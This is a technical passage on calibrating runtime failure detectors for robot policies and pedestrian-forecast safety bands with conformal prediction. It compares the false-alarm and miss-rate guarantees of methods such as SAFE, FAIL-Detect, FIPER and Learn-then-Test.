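Diquigiovanni and colleagues use the absolute value of the deviation, so their band also has a lower edge. An unusually low danger score is no reason for an alarm, so monitors generally drop this edge. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots whose neural networks turn images and written instructions into movements, sets the lower edge to minus infinity. *Foresight* (2026), a detector for long manipulation tasks, computes R without the absolute value, as in the formula above. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot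 Policies* (2025) keeps the absolute value but uses only the upper edge. Its bound on false alarms still holds, because α covers exits through either edge. But a successful run with an unusually low score can raise q, which needlessly makes the monitor less sensitive. If scores deviate upwards and downwards equally often, the false alarm rate is only about half of α.

Some monitors follow several scores at once, such as one for unfamiliar camera images and one for erratic plans. If two scores each have their own band at level α and either can trigger the alarm, the false alarm rate can reach 2α. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data*, solve this by taking the maximum in R over the curves as well as over time. One value of q then serves all the curves, and α bounds the probability that any of them crosses its threshold. *Failure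 Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* instead requires two scores to exceed their thresholds at the same time, so false alarms are no more frequent than with either score alone.

An earlier method, from *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data* (Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2013), approximates each curve by a combination of a few basic shapes. It finds a region that contains most of the coefficients and converts that region into a band. The guarantee covers the approximation, not the curve itself. This would be a serious gap for a monitor, because the approximation may smooth away a brief spike in the danger score.

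Lei and colleagues also considered a band based on the largest absolute value of the curve. It needs no approximation, but they judged it usually too wide to be useful. Subtracting μ(t) and dividing by s(t) largely solves this problem. The band Lei and colleagues proposed can split into separate strips when the curves form distinct groups, whereas the band of Diquigiovanni and colleagues fills the space between them. This difference matters little for a one-sided monitor, which ignores everything below the upper edge.

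### A worked example

Suppose a task has three time steps, and the first part of the runs gives μ = (1, 2, 2) and s = (0.5, 1, 0.5). One successful run in the second part has the scores (1.2, 2.9, 2.1). Its scaled excesses are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, so R = 0.9. All nine runs in the second part, sorted by R, give

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8.

With α = 0.1, the required rank is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so q = 1.8. The threshold curve is

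(1 + 1.8 × 0.5, 2 + 1.8 × 1, 2 + 1.8 × 0.5) = (1.9, 3.8, 2.9),

and a new successful run crosses it with probability 1/10.

A new run scores (1.5, 3.0, 3.1). The monitor raises no alarm at the first two steps, then raises one at step three because 3.1 is above 2.9. The run's R is 2.2, higher than that of any calibration run. Its score rose by only 0.1 between steps two and three, but the threshold is lower at step three, so even 3.0 would have raised an alarm there.

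A constant threshold cannot make this distinction. If the calibration run with R = 1.8 reached that value at step two, its score there was 3.8, the highest of any calibration run. A constant threshold calibrated on the same nine peaks would then be 3.8 and would not flag the new run.

### Choosing the modulation function

Only the shape of s(t) matters, because doubling it everywhere halves every R and therefore q, so the band doesn't move. The simplest choice is a constant, which places the threshold at a fixed distance above the reference curve. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that represents the scene as a graph of objects, tries both a constant and a function that widens the band wherever expert demonstrations differ from one another.

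A natural choice of the second kind is the standard deviation of the scores at each time step. Diquigiovanni and colleagues illustrate the difference with 198 simulated curves whose spread changes over time. At α = 0.1, the constant band was so wide where the curves varied little that it contained all of them there, so a monitor using it would hardly ever raise an alarm in those periods. The band based on the standard deviation covered about 98% of new curves at each point, spreading the permitted 10% of errors fairly evenly over time.

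The standard deviation is sensitive to outliers, however, so Diquigiovanni and colleagues propose a *trimmed maximum*. Of the m curves in the first part of the data, they keep the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ with the smallest maximum deviation from μ(t). If that number exceeds m, they keep all the curves. At each time, s(t) is the largest deviation among the kept curves, rescaled so that s(t) integrates to 1. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses the same idea in a robot monitor, so that the bulk of the runs, rather than a few extreme ones, shapes the band.

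However, the formula discards no curves until the first part has 19 runs at α = 0.1, or 39 at α = 0.05. With fewer runs, the trimmed maximum is just the ordinary maximum, which is even more sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation.

Diquigiovanni and colleagues compare modulation functions by the area between the band's two edges. Their main efficiency result starts from a version of the trimmed maximum that is not permitted in practice, because it is computed from the second part of the data, which also determines q. With this version, the band extends at each time exactly as far as the farthest curve it keeps. A band of constant width must be as wide everywhere as the kept curves require at their widest point, so its area is at least as large. The areas are equal only if the largest deviation is the same at almost all times.

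They then prove that, as both parts grow, the permitted version, computed from the first part, converges to the same function as the forbidden version, provided that the reference curve also converges. With enough data, the trimmed maximum therefore gives a band no larger than the constant one. They also prove that the forbidden version gives a smaller band than any other modulation function that does not exceed it at the moments when the discarded curves deviate most.

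These theorems promise nothing for a small calibration set, and they don't show that the trimmed maximum is the best choice in general. The simulations, with a nominal coverage of 90%, give these average areas:

| Simulated curves | Sample size | Constant | Standard deviation | Trimmed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spread throughout | 18 | 8.11 | 10.09 | 11.64 |
| Equal spread throughout | 1,998 | 7.06 | 7.07 | 7.13 |
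| Little spread in the middle | 18 | 0.142 | 0.165 | 0.185 |
| Little spread in the middle | 1,998 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.117 |
| Little spread in the middle, with outliers | 18 | 0.246 | 0.448 | 0.505 |
| Little spread in the middle, with outliers | 1,998 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.131 |

With 18 curves, the constant band was the smallest in every setting, even where the spread varied over time. Nine curves are too few to estimate the shape of s(t) or, at α = 0.1, to allow any trimming. With 1,998 curves, the standard deviation did best where the spread varied, and the trimmed maximum did best once outliers were present. Real-robot calibration sets often contain a few dozen runs or fewer, so a constant s(t) is a sensible default for them.

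A bad estimate of s(t) at a single time step can spoil the whole band. Danger scores often start low and nearly identical in all runs, so the estimated spread there is very small. If s had been 0.05 instead of 0.5 at step one of the worked example, the run that scored 1.2 there would have had a scaled excess of 4. That would have raised q to at least 4 and the thresholds at steps two and three to at least 6 and 4. The run that scored (1.5, 3.0, 3.1) would still have set off an alarm, but at step one, where its score was barely unusual. A failure that showed only at later steps would probably have gone unnoticed. A designer can prevent this by adding a small constant to s(t), again without using the second part of the runs.

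Differences in timing between curves cause another problem. Diquigiovanni and colleagues applied their bands to the growth rates of 54 girls and 39 boys between the ages of 4 and 18. Boys have a sharp growth spurt at around 13, but the exact age varies, so the mean curve fits none of them well. Robot runs can differ in the same way if, for instance, one reaches the grasp at step 40 and another at step 60. For the boys, the trimmed maximum gave an average width of 2.69, against 3.33 for the constant band, at a nominal coverage of only 50%. For the girls, the standard deviation gave a wider band than the constant did (3.24 against 2.90).

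Area is also only a rough guide to how well a monitor detects failures. A band can have a small area and still be high at the one moment when failures show. The comparison uses only successful curves, so it cannot identify that moment.

### Bounding misses with the same number

So far, the band bounds only false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* points out that a comparable guarantee for detecting failures would need failure data. A designer who has such data can derive that guarantee from the run-level deviation R.

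Suppose the designer has M failed runs and computes R for each of them with the same μ(t) and s(t) as before. These runs must not have influenced μ(t) or s(t). The multiplier is now c, the ⌊ε(M + 1)⌋-th smallest of the M values, and the threshold curve is μ(t) + c · s(t). If a new failed run is exchangeable with the M old ones and there are no ties, its R is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 ranks. The run escapes without an alarm only if it ranks among the lowest ⌊ε(M + 1)⌋, so

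P(no alarm during the run | run fails) = ⌊ε(M + 1)⌋/(M + 1) ≤ ε.

The multiplier for failed runs comes from the bottom of the sorted list, rather than the top as it did for successful runs. A useful threshold again requires at least 1/ε − 1 failed runs.

In the worked example, suppose nine failed runs have

R = 1.1, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.9, 4.5, 5.0.

For a miss rate of at most 10%, the rank is ⌊0.1 × 10⌋ = 1, so the multiplier can be at most 1.1. The false alarm bound at α = 0.1 requires a multiplier of at least 1.8. No multiplier satisfies both, because one failure looked more normal than three of the nine successes. If the miss rate limit is raised to 20% (ε = 0.2), the rank is 2 and the multiplier can be at most 1.9, so any multiplier from 1.8 to 1.9 satisfies both.

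When the two requirements conflict, the designer must decide which error matters more. Taking the lower of the two multipliers always keeps the miss bound, since lowering a threshold can only add alarms. At ε = 0.1, this means a multiplier of 1.1 and a threshold curve of (1.55, 3.1, 2.55), which three of the nine successful calibration runs would have crossed. Similarly, taking the higher multiplier always keeps the false alarm bound. To satisfy both, the designer must find a score that better separates failures from successes, or accept a larger α or ε.

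Even when the two multipliers are compatible, both guarantees may not hold, because each is an average over all calibration sets, including those that produce a conflict. A designer who deploys the monitor only when there is no conflict selects calibration sets in which successes happened to look especially normal and failures especially abnormal, and the average error rates among those sets can be higher than α and ε. The confidence bounds for a single monitor from the previous section avoid this problem because they apply to each list of R values separately, but they require more runs.

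### When the alarm sounds

Neither bound depends on when the alarm sounds. A failed run counts as detected even if the first alarm comes at the last time step, long after the robot has dropped the object. As an extreme example, suppose the danger score is just the elapsed time. With a constant threshold slightly above the duration of normal successful runs, it would catch every failure that continues until the time limit but give no useful warning. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* found a milder form of this problem with running totals, which flagged failed runs mainly because those runs lasted longer.

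Researchers therefore measure detection time separately, usually as the average time of the first alarm in the failures that the monitor caught. This number is misleading by itself. As *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* notes, a detector that raises an alarm immediately in every run has an excellent detection time and is useless. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines accuracy and speed in one measure, timestep-wise accuracy:

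½ × [(sum of 1 − tᵢ/T over the detected failures)/(number of failures) + share of successes without an alarm].

Here tᵢ is the time of the first alarm in the i-th detected failure, and T is the length of a run. A monitor gets 0.5 if it always raises an alarm at the start, if it never raises one, or if it identifies every failure correctly but only at the final step.

Simultaneous coverage tends to delay alarms because it requires a higher threshold than pointwise coverage does. In the experiments in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, which included conditions absent from the calibration runs, the band raised its alarms 47% of the way through failed runs on average. A threshold set separately for each time step raised them 30% of the way through, but it flagged 35% of successful runs, compared with 16% for the band.

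A designer can make s(t) smaller early in the run, which lowers the threshold there, so some alarms come sooner. To compensate, q rises, which raises the threshold later in the run. The bound on false alarms stays at α.

With failed runs, the designer can also count late warnings as misses. If each run's moment of failure is marked, the maximum in R can stop a fixed time before that moment, as in the flight tests of Feldman, Harp and colleagues. The target ε then bounds the share of failures without a timely warning. A band calibrated on successes alone can't do this, because successful runs have no moment of failure.

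## Failure detectors calibrated on successful robot runs

Most robot failure detectors are calibrated only on successful runs, because failures are scarce and varied. In Xu and colleagues' nut-and-peg task, a single trained policy failed in six ways: it missed the nut, dropped it early, dropped it late, or left it on the peg at one of three wrong angles. A detector trained on some of these failures may not recognise the others. Failures also become scarcer as policies improve. In another of their tasks, moving a can into a bin, the policy succeeded 98% of the time, so 1,000 runs produced only about 20 failures. Deliberately causing failures on real hardware can also damage the robot or its surroundings.

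Calibrating on successful runs keeps the false alarm rate at or below α on average, but does not limit how often the detector misses a failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds this one-sided guarantee throughout the recent literature, including in the 2026 detectors FailureSpot and Hide-and-Seek.

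### What an alarm means

In this guarantee, α limits the share of successful runs that set off an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. *SAFE* states that a run whose score leaves the band can be declared a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", which is easy to misread as meaning that 95% of alarms are genuine when α = 0.05.

Suppose a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the detector catches 60 of those failures. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 successful runs. Only 60 of the 105 alarms, or 57%, are genuine.

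In general, let π be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the detector catches, and a the false alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

With d = 0.6 and a = 0.05, the share of alarms that are genuine reaches 95% only if the robot fails in at least 61% of its runs. A designer who calibrates on successes has an upper bound on a but no lower bound on d, and so cannot guarantee that any particular share of alarms is genuine. An alarm by itself shows only that such a high score would be unusual in a successful run.

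### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues call their detector FAIL-Detect. It has two parts, a score and a functional band, and each can be replaced separately. The team compared nine scores, and two learned ones did best overall in simulation.

One of them uses *random network distillation*. The designer freezes a neural network with random weights, then trains a second network to reproduce its outputs on observations and actions from successful demonstrations. The score is the squared difference between the two outputs. It should be small in familiar situations, where the second network has learned to imitate the first, and larger in unfamiliar ones.

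The other score, logpZO, uses *flow matching*, a technique for training a network to transform one distribution into another. Here the network learns to turn observations O into Gaussian noise Z. At each point O + s(Z − O) on the straight line between them, with s from 0 to 1, it predicts the direction Z − O. When the robot makes a new observation O, the detector takes one full step in the direction f(O, 0) that the network predicts at the start of the line. The score is the squared length of the result:

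score = ‖O + f(O, 0)‖².

Xu and colleagues expect a familiar observation to land on something like a typical noise sample and an unfamiliar one to land farther out. The mathematics suggests a slightly different explanation. If the noise is drawn independently of the observation during training, as is usual, the network has no information about Z at the start of the line. Its best prediction there is the average direction, −O, which makes the score zero. The score therefore mostly measures the network's error relative to this ideal prediction, which should be larger for observations unlike the training data. On this view, logpZO works much like random network distillation. The conformal bound holds under either explanation.

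In simulation, Xu and colleagues tested four manipulation tasks: Square (fitting a nut onto a peg), Can, Toolhang (assembling a frame) and Transport (passing a hammer between two arms). They had plenty of calibration data for policies trained with flow matching, with 224 to 296 successful runs per task for the reference curve and another 523 to 693 for the width of the band. They set α = 0.05 and tested on 1,000 new runs per task under unchanged conditions, plus 2,000 with a shifted camera.

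They report results as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. The best score for each test reached about 76% on average in simulation. A detector with that balanced accuracy and a false alarm rate of exactly 5% would catch 57% of failures. The 76% somewhat overstates the performance a designer could expect, because it uses the best score for each test, and a designer has to choose a score before seeing the results. It also combines results from unchanged conditions with results from the shifted camera. Still, the detector needed no examples of failure, and the alarms often coincided with visible events, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper.

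On hardware, the corresponding average was about 74%, in tests that were harder than ordinary operation. In one, a person pulled the towel out of place after the robot's first fold. In others, the towel started crumpled or had an unfamiliar colour. For some of these tests, Xu and colleagues calibrated a separate band on successful runs from the same altered setting, so the calibration and test runs were still comparable.

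The hardware samples were small. The disturbed towel task had five failures in 50 runs, and Xu and colleagues put all five in the test set. Catching one more failure raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 10. Some of the bands also had too few calibration runs to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The crumpled towel band's width was set using 13 runs, so the lowest bound it can guarantee is 1/14, or about 7%.

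The paper's appendix computes each run's deviation as the reference curve minus the score, but the correct deviation is the score minus the reference curve. The order is probably a misprint, since the rest of the method concerns an upper threshold. An implementation that follows the appendix would measure how far the score drops below the curve. In the worked example of the previous section, the run that rose above the curve by up to 0.9 would get a deviation of −0.2. A threshold based on such deviations does not bound false alarms, because they don't measure how far the score rises.

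The appendix also sets the width at the ordinary (1 − α)-quantile of the deviations, without the correction from n to n + 1. The omission hardly matters with 500 or more runs, but the ordinary towel task has only 23. Its uncorrected 95% quantile is the 22nd smallest deviation, which a new successful run exceeds with probability 2/24, or 8.3%. The correction would lower this probability to 4.2%.

### Constant and time-varying thresholds for the same score

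Xu and colleagues also compared a constant threshold with a functional band on the STAC score of Agia and colleagues, which adds up the disagreement between a robot's successive plans. These are the results under unchanged conditions:

| Task | Average completion (steps) | Weighted accuracy, constant | Weighted accuracy, band | Average alarm step, constant | Average alarm step, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
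| Square | 151 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 352 | 119 |
| Transport | 469 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 655 | 313 |
| Toolhang | 480 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 662 | 295 |
| Can | 116 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 384 | 306 |

The band raised its alarms earlier on every task and was more accurate on every task except Can. The running total explains much of the difference in timing. In a successful run, the total rises until the end, so a constant threshold must exceed the final totals of nearly all successful runs. A failing run may accumulate disagreement twice as fast and still take a long time to reach that threshold. A band can start low and rise with the normal total, so it can flag the run as soon as the total is unusually high for that time.

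Xu and colleagues calculate *weighted accuracy* in an unusual way. They multiply the share of failures a detector catches by the share of runs that succeed, multiply the share of successful runs it doesn't flag by the share of runs that fail, and add the two. When the robot usually succeeds, the result therefore depends almost entirely on the detection rate. The flow-matching policy succeeded in 90% of its Square runs. If the table refers to that policy, the constant threshold caught between 31% and 42% of the failures, and the band caught between 73% and 84%.

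By the same calculation, the exception on Can is weak evidence. The constant threshold caught about 30% of the failures and the band about 21%, but there were only about 20 failures in 1,000 runs, so the threshold caught about six and the band about four. The difference on Square is based on about 100 failures, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Failed runs that last until the time limit

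A successful run on Square took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The constant STAC threshold raised its alarm at step 352 on average, long after nearly every successful run would have finished. A simple timer set to step 211, three standard deviations above the average duration, would have been a better detector. It would catch every failure still running at that point, 141 steps earlier than STAC did on average, and it would flag very few successes, provided that their durations don't have a long tail. The designer could calibrate the timer by conformal prediction, using the duration of each successful run as its score. The band raised its alarm at step 119 on average, when most successful runs are still in progress, so a timer set to that step would flag most successes as well.

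This confound affects any benchmark that stops a run when the robot succeeds but lets failed runs continue until a time limit. LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated household tasks, works this way. *SAFE* points out that elapsed time alone would perfectly separate failures from successes on LIBERO.

For its main comparison on LIBERO, *SAFE* removes the clock's advantage by cutting every run of a task to the length of the shortest one, but this also ignores failures that show only later. In its other simulated benchmark and on its real robot, all runs of a task continue for the same number of steps whether or not the robot has succeeded. Podolinsky and colleagues instead use an AI model, Gemini, to label from video the moment each failure becomes apparent, and they count later alarms as misses. When the robot is merely too slow, they place the failure at the end of the run. A clock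 could still catch those cases, but they are rare in the data.

### SAFE

FAIL-Detect needs a separate calibration for each task. *SAFE* covers many tasks by using the internal features of *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The idea is that such a model may represent trouble similarly across tasks, such as stacking cups and opening a drawer. In a two-dimensional plot of one model's features on LIBERO, failing runs from different tasks gathered in the same region. On a real robot, the plot did not clearly separate failing runs from successful ones.

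At each step, *SAFE* takes the feature vector from the model's final layer and feeds it to a network with one or two layers. One version assigns each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values over time. The other is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs a score between 0 and 1 at each step. Both learn from successful *and* failed runs, with every step of a failed run labelled as a failure.

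The calibration, however, uses only successful runs, so training on failures can improve the score but doesn't create a bound on misses.

*SAFE* compares scores by the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% corresponds to guessing. On new runs of familiar tasks, the recurrent version averaged 82.3% over four simulated settings and the summing version 81.4%. A much simpler score, based on the distance to the nearest stored features from successes and failures, reached 81.3%, so learning a score gained at most one percentage point on these tasks. The recurrent version's results varied widely between models, from about 70% for OpenVLA to 93% for π₀-FAST.

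These figures describe only the score. *SAFE* measures the false alarms and misses of its calibrated band only on tasks absent from the calibration set, where the guarantee need not hold, so those results cannot confirm or refute the bound for familiar tasks.

### FIPER

FIPER, the detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, scores how unfamiliar a robot's observations are and how uncertain its plans are, and raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds at the same moment. Using unfamiliarity alone could cause false alarms, because a robot may see a block of a new size and still stack it correctly.

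The observation score uses random network distillation, applied to the policy's own compressed representation of the camera images. For the plan score, the policy produces a batch of possible plans from the same observation. FIPER divides the space of the gripper's planned positions into cells and, for each future step, computes the entropy

−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of plans that fall in a given cell and the sum runs over all cells. The plan score is the sum of these entropies over the steps of the plan.

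Entropy works better than variance when a task has several good solutions. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their variance is large, but each step has an entropy of only 1 bit, no matter how far apart the two paths are. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits. Entropy thus distinguishes a choice between two clear options from plans scattered over many cells. FIPER sums each score over a short sliding window so that one odd step is less likely to cause an alarm.

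The paper's propositions bound the false alarm rate at α for a constant threshold, a functional band, and the combined alarm. Requiring both scores to signal a failure raises the miss rate, because a failure that affects only one score goes undetected.

In tests on three simulated and two real tasks, the combinations gave these average rates:

| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
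|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | band | 16% | 28% |
| both scores are high | constant | 13% | 41% |
| both scores are high | separate for each time step | 35% | 9% |
| either score is high | band | 82% | 2% |
| either score is high | constant | 57% | 7% |

Each figure is an average over ten targets from α = 0.01 to 0.10, so the average target was 5.5%. All the measured false alarm rates are far above that. This doesn't contradict the propositions, because the tests included altered objects and starting positions by design, and the same successful runs were used both to train the observation score and to set the thresholds.

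The "either" rows show how far the individual scores were from their targets. If each band had kept its false alarm rate at α, an alarm triggered by either score would have flagged at most 2α of the successes, or 11% on average. The actual rate was 82%, so at least one of the two scores must have flagged at least 41% of successes on its own. Requiring both scores to trigger the alarm lowered the false alarm rate to 16%, an empirical reduction that the propositions do not predict.

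The real tasks also had too little calibration data to guarantee most of the target false alarm rates. With 10 successful runs, a constant threshold can guarantee a rate of 10% but not 9%. For a band, splitting the runs evenly leaves five to set the width, which is too few to guarantee any of the ten target rates.

FIPER's main results, including a balanced accuracy of 78%, use a threshold set separately for each time step. The propositions do not cover this type of threshold. The researchers chose it and the window length because they gave the best combination of accuracy and speed across the test environments. They chose settings for the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the absolute figures are probably optimistic for a new task.

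The band matched the threshold's balanced accuracy of 78%, with fewer false alarms but more misses. It also has a proven guarantee for comparable runs. An operator who has to stop a production line at each alarm might well prefer the band. For a robot working next to people, the more sensitive threshold may be worth the extra interruptions.

### Calibrating on failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate on both successful and failed runs, to bound false alarms and misses together. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small recurrent network that takes the internal features of a vision-language-action model as input, much as *SAFE* does. The main difference is that its training leaves out everything after the moment of failure, so that the network learns what precedes a mistake rather than its aftermath, such as a dropped object. When Podolinsky and colleagues instead labelled every step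 of a failed run, as *SAFE* does, a measure of early detection fell by 23 to 28% on familiar tasks from LIBERO-X, a larger and more varied relative of LIBERO.

They set the threshold with a procedure called *Learn-then-Test*. The designer chooses a maximum false alarm rate α, a minimum share β of failures to catch in time, and an error probability δ, here 0.1. The procedure then works as follows:

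1. For each candidate threshold, count the successful calibration runs that set off an alarm and the failed ones that get no alarm in time.
2. Use the binomial distribution to calculate how likely counts this low would be if the true false alarm rate were above α, or the true share of timely detections below β.
3. Accept the threshold only if both probabilities are very small, with a stricter limit to allow for the number of thresholds tested.
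4. Of the accepted thresholds, use the one that caught the most calibration failures in time. If there are none, report that the targets cannot be certified.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every accepted threshold meets both targets. This guarantee applies to the particular calibrated detector, as does the binomial bound of Tong and colleagues. It requires failures in the calibration set. Podolinsky and colleagues had 92 to 120 failures and 66 to 90 successes in each LIBERO-X calibration set.

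They compared Learn-then-Test with a constant conformal threshold and a functional band, both calibrated only on successful runs. The table shows results on familiar tasks, averaged over 14 different splits of the data. "Caught" means flagged at or before the moment of failure.

| Target α | Constant: false alarms | Constant: caught | Band: false alarms | Band: caught | Learn-then-Test: false alarms | Learn-then-Test: caught |
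|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 53% | 9.8% | 34% | none certified | none certified |
| 20% | 19.2% | 73% | 18.0% | 54% | 10.4% | 58% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 83% | 27.8% | 71% | 15.2% | 68% |
| 50% | 46.1% | 92% | 49.0% | 91% | 31.1% | 85% |

Both conformal methods kept the average false alarm rate at or just below the target, as guaranteed. Podolinsky and colleagues are more critical because the constant threshold met its target in only 57 to 71% of the repetitions, and they warn of a false sense of safety. The warning is fair if a user takes α as a limit for each individual detector, but the conformal guarantee is marginal, so it limits only the average false alarm rate across detectors.

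The scatter is also about as large as expected. With roughly 80 successes for calibration, the true false alarm rate of a detector calibrated at α = 0.10 has a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points. Measuring that rate on another 80 or so successes adds a similar amount of noise, which brings the combined standard deviation to nearly 5 points. The observed standard deviations were 4.4 points for the constant threshold and 5.8 for the band.

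The band caught fewer failures in time than the constant threshold at every target, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found for STAC on most tasks. This may be because the band has to estimate a whole curve from fewer than 100 successes. The scores also differ. STAC's running total rises steadily in every run, so a threshold that rises with it has an advantage. That advantage mostly disappears when the score stays near the same level throughout a successful run. In FIPER's tests, the band caught more failures than the constant threshold but raised slightly more false alarms. A designer can't assume that either is better and should compare them on separate data.

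Learn-then-Test met both targets on familiar tasks whenever it certified a threshold. But it certified one in only 7 of the 14 repetitions at targets of 20% and 30%, and in 10 at 50%. Because it adds a safety margin, its false alarm rates were well below the targets and it caught fewer failures than the constant threshold.

The certified detection rates were also modest. With α at 20%, the highest rate of timely detection that the procedure could certify in at least half the repetitions was 35%, although the detectors caught 58% of failures. With α at 15%, it could certify only 15%. An alarm that sounded at the start of a random 15% of runs would meet both of those targets without using any data from the robot, so the certificate alone does not rule out a useless detector. The measured performance at this setting was much better, with 39% of failures caught and 5% false alarms.

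A lower bound on the detection rate lets us calculate a lower bound on the share of alarms that are genuine. Podolinsky and colleagues do this by replacing d and a in Bayes' rule with the certified values β and α. With both targets at 15%, the bound is 58%, the same as the share of runs that fail in this dataset, because the guaranteed detection rate equals the permitted false alarm rate. Targets of 35% for detection and 20% for false alarms raise the bound to 71%. On a robot that fails in 10% of its runs, those targets would guarantee only that at least 16% of alarms are genuine.

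## Bands around predicted motion in vehicle control

A self-driving car that predicts where pedestrians will walk can compare their predicted paths with its own planned path, without first learning a danger score. The predictions will have some error, which a functional band can bound. The band then surrounds a pedestrian's predicted path instead of a curve of danger scores.

Let Ŷₜ be a pedestrian's predicted position t steps ahead and Yₜ the actual position. A calibration case consists of one forecast and the motion that followed it. Its run-level deviation is the largest scaled prediction error,

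R = max over t of ‖Yₜ − Ŷₜ‖ / s(t),

where ‖ ‖ stands for distance. The forecast replaces the reference curve μ(t), so each case has its own. The modulation function s(t) usually grows with t, because forecasts get worse further ahead. The multiplier q comes from the sorted calibration values of R, as before. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, the pedestrian stays within q · s(t) of the predicted position at every step with probability at least 1 − α. With several pedestrians, the maximum covers all of them as well as all time steps.

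The distance q · s(t) is the band's half-width. The monitor subtracts it from the predicted distance between car and pedestrian, and flags the situation if the result is below a safe distance d at any future step. Suppose the predicted distances one, two and three seconds ahead are 5.0, 3.2 and 3.4 metres, the half-widths are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 metres, and d is 2 metres. The differences are 4.6, 2.3 and 1.9 metres. The monitor flags the situation because the difference three seconds ahead is below d, although the car and pedestrian are predicted to be closest two seconds ahead.

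Now suppose that a situation is unsafe but the monitor didn't flag it. At some step the car really was closer than d to the pedestrian, while the predicted distance was at least d + q · s(t). The pedestrian must therefore have been more than q · s(t) away from the predicted position, which means outside the band. Hence

P(unsafe and unflagged) ≤ P(pedestrian leaves the band) ≤ α.

### Why this is not a bound on the miss rate

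The driver alert of Luo and colleagues bounds the share of *unsafe* cases that go unflagged. The forecast band bounds the share of *all* cases that are both unsafe and unflagged. If a share π of cases is unsafe, then

miss rate = P(unsafe and unflagged)/π ≤ α/π.

With 1% of cases unsafe and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 5, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 would be unsafe and pedestrians could leave the band in 500, so the monitor could miss every unsafe case and still meet its guarantee. Some of the unsafe cases are likely to be among those 500, because a pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road is both dangerous and hard to predict.

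A miss rate of at most 5% would require α = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and so at least 1,999 calibration cases. Calibrating on unsafe cases requires only 19 of them, but finding 19 takes about 1,900 cases on average, so the forecast band saves no data. With 1,999 cases, the band's width depends on the single worst prediction, so it will probably be very wide and cause many false alarms. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

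With a band around the predicted motion, nobody has to label which calibration cases were unsafe. The designer can also change the safe distance or the car's plan without recalibrating, as long as the pedestrians don't react to the change.

The joint probability is more useful for planning. A planner can apply the same test as a constraint and carry out only plans that the monitor would not flag, so α bounds the overall probability that an executed plan turns out unsafe. But an α of 0.05 is a weak guarantee for a car that would get into danger in 1% of cases without this constraint.

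### Dividing the error across the horizon

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built such a planner in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. They calibrate a separate half-width for each time step instead of taking a maximum over time, and they divide α by the number of steps so that the error probabilities add up to at most α.

The bands were tested on three simulated pedestrians over 2.5 seconds, with 2,000 calibration runs. The pedestrians stayed inside the band throughout in 498 of 500 test runs (99.6%), although the target was 95%. Large errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur in the same runs, so adding the per-step probabilities counts many of these runs more than once. This makes the band wider than necessary, so the robot has to take longer detours or may find no acceptable path.

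Replanning at every step reduces this caution, because safety then depends on the one-step-ahead forecasts, which are the most accurate. Lindemann and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe run is still at most α if the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step. Over the 500 test runs, replanning lowered the average cost from 414 to 367, where the cost penalised high speeds.

They also drove a car through an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 drives. This is a good result, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, for three reasons:

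- Each drive had 60 planning steps, but the team divided α by only 30 because calibration data were limited.
- For each look-ahead time they used the smallest half-width found at any point in the drive.
- They allowed the planner to relax the safety constraint, because its model of the car didn't match the simulator's.

The first two changes make the band narrower than the theorem requires. The team had enough calibration cases to divide by 60 (1,500, when 1,199 were required), but each half-width would then have been the largest error in the calibration set.

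Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) avoid the division in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* by calibrating one maximum over the whole horizon, as in the formula for R above. Their main contribution is a way to choose s(t). They give each time step a weight w(t) = 1/s(t), require the weights to sum to 1, and search for the weights that minimize the (1 − α)-quantile of R. Without the fixed sum, the search could shrink R to zero by shrinking all the weights. They choose the weights on one set of runs and compute q on another, so the guarantee still holds.

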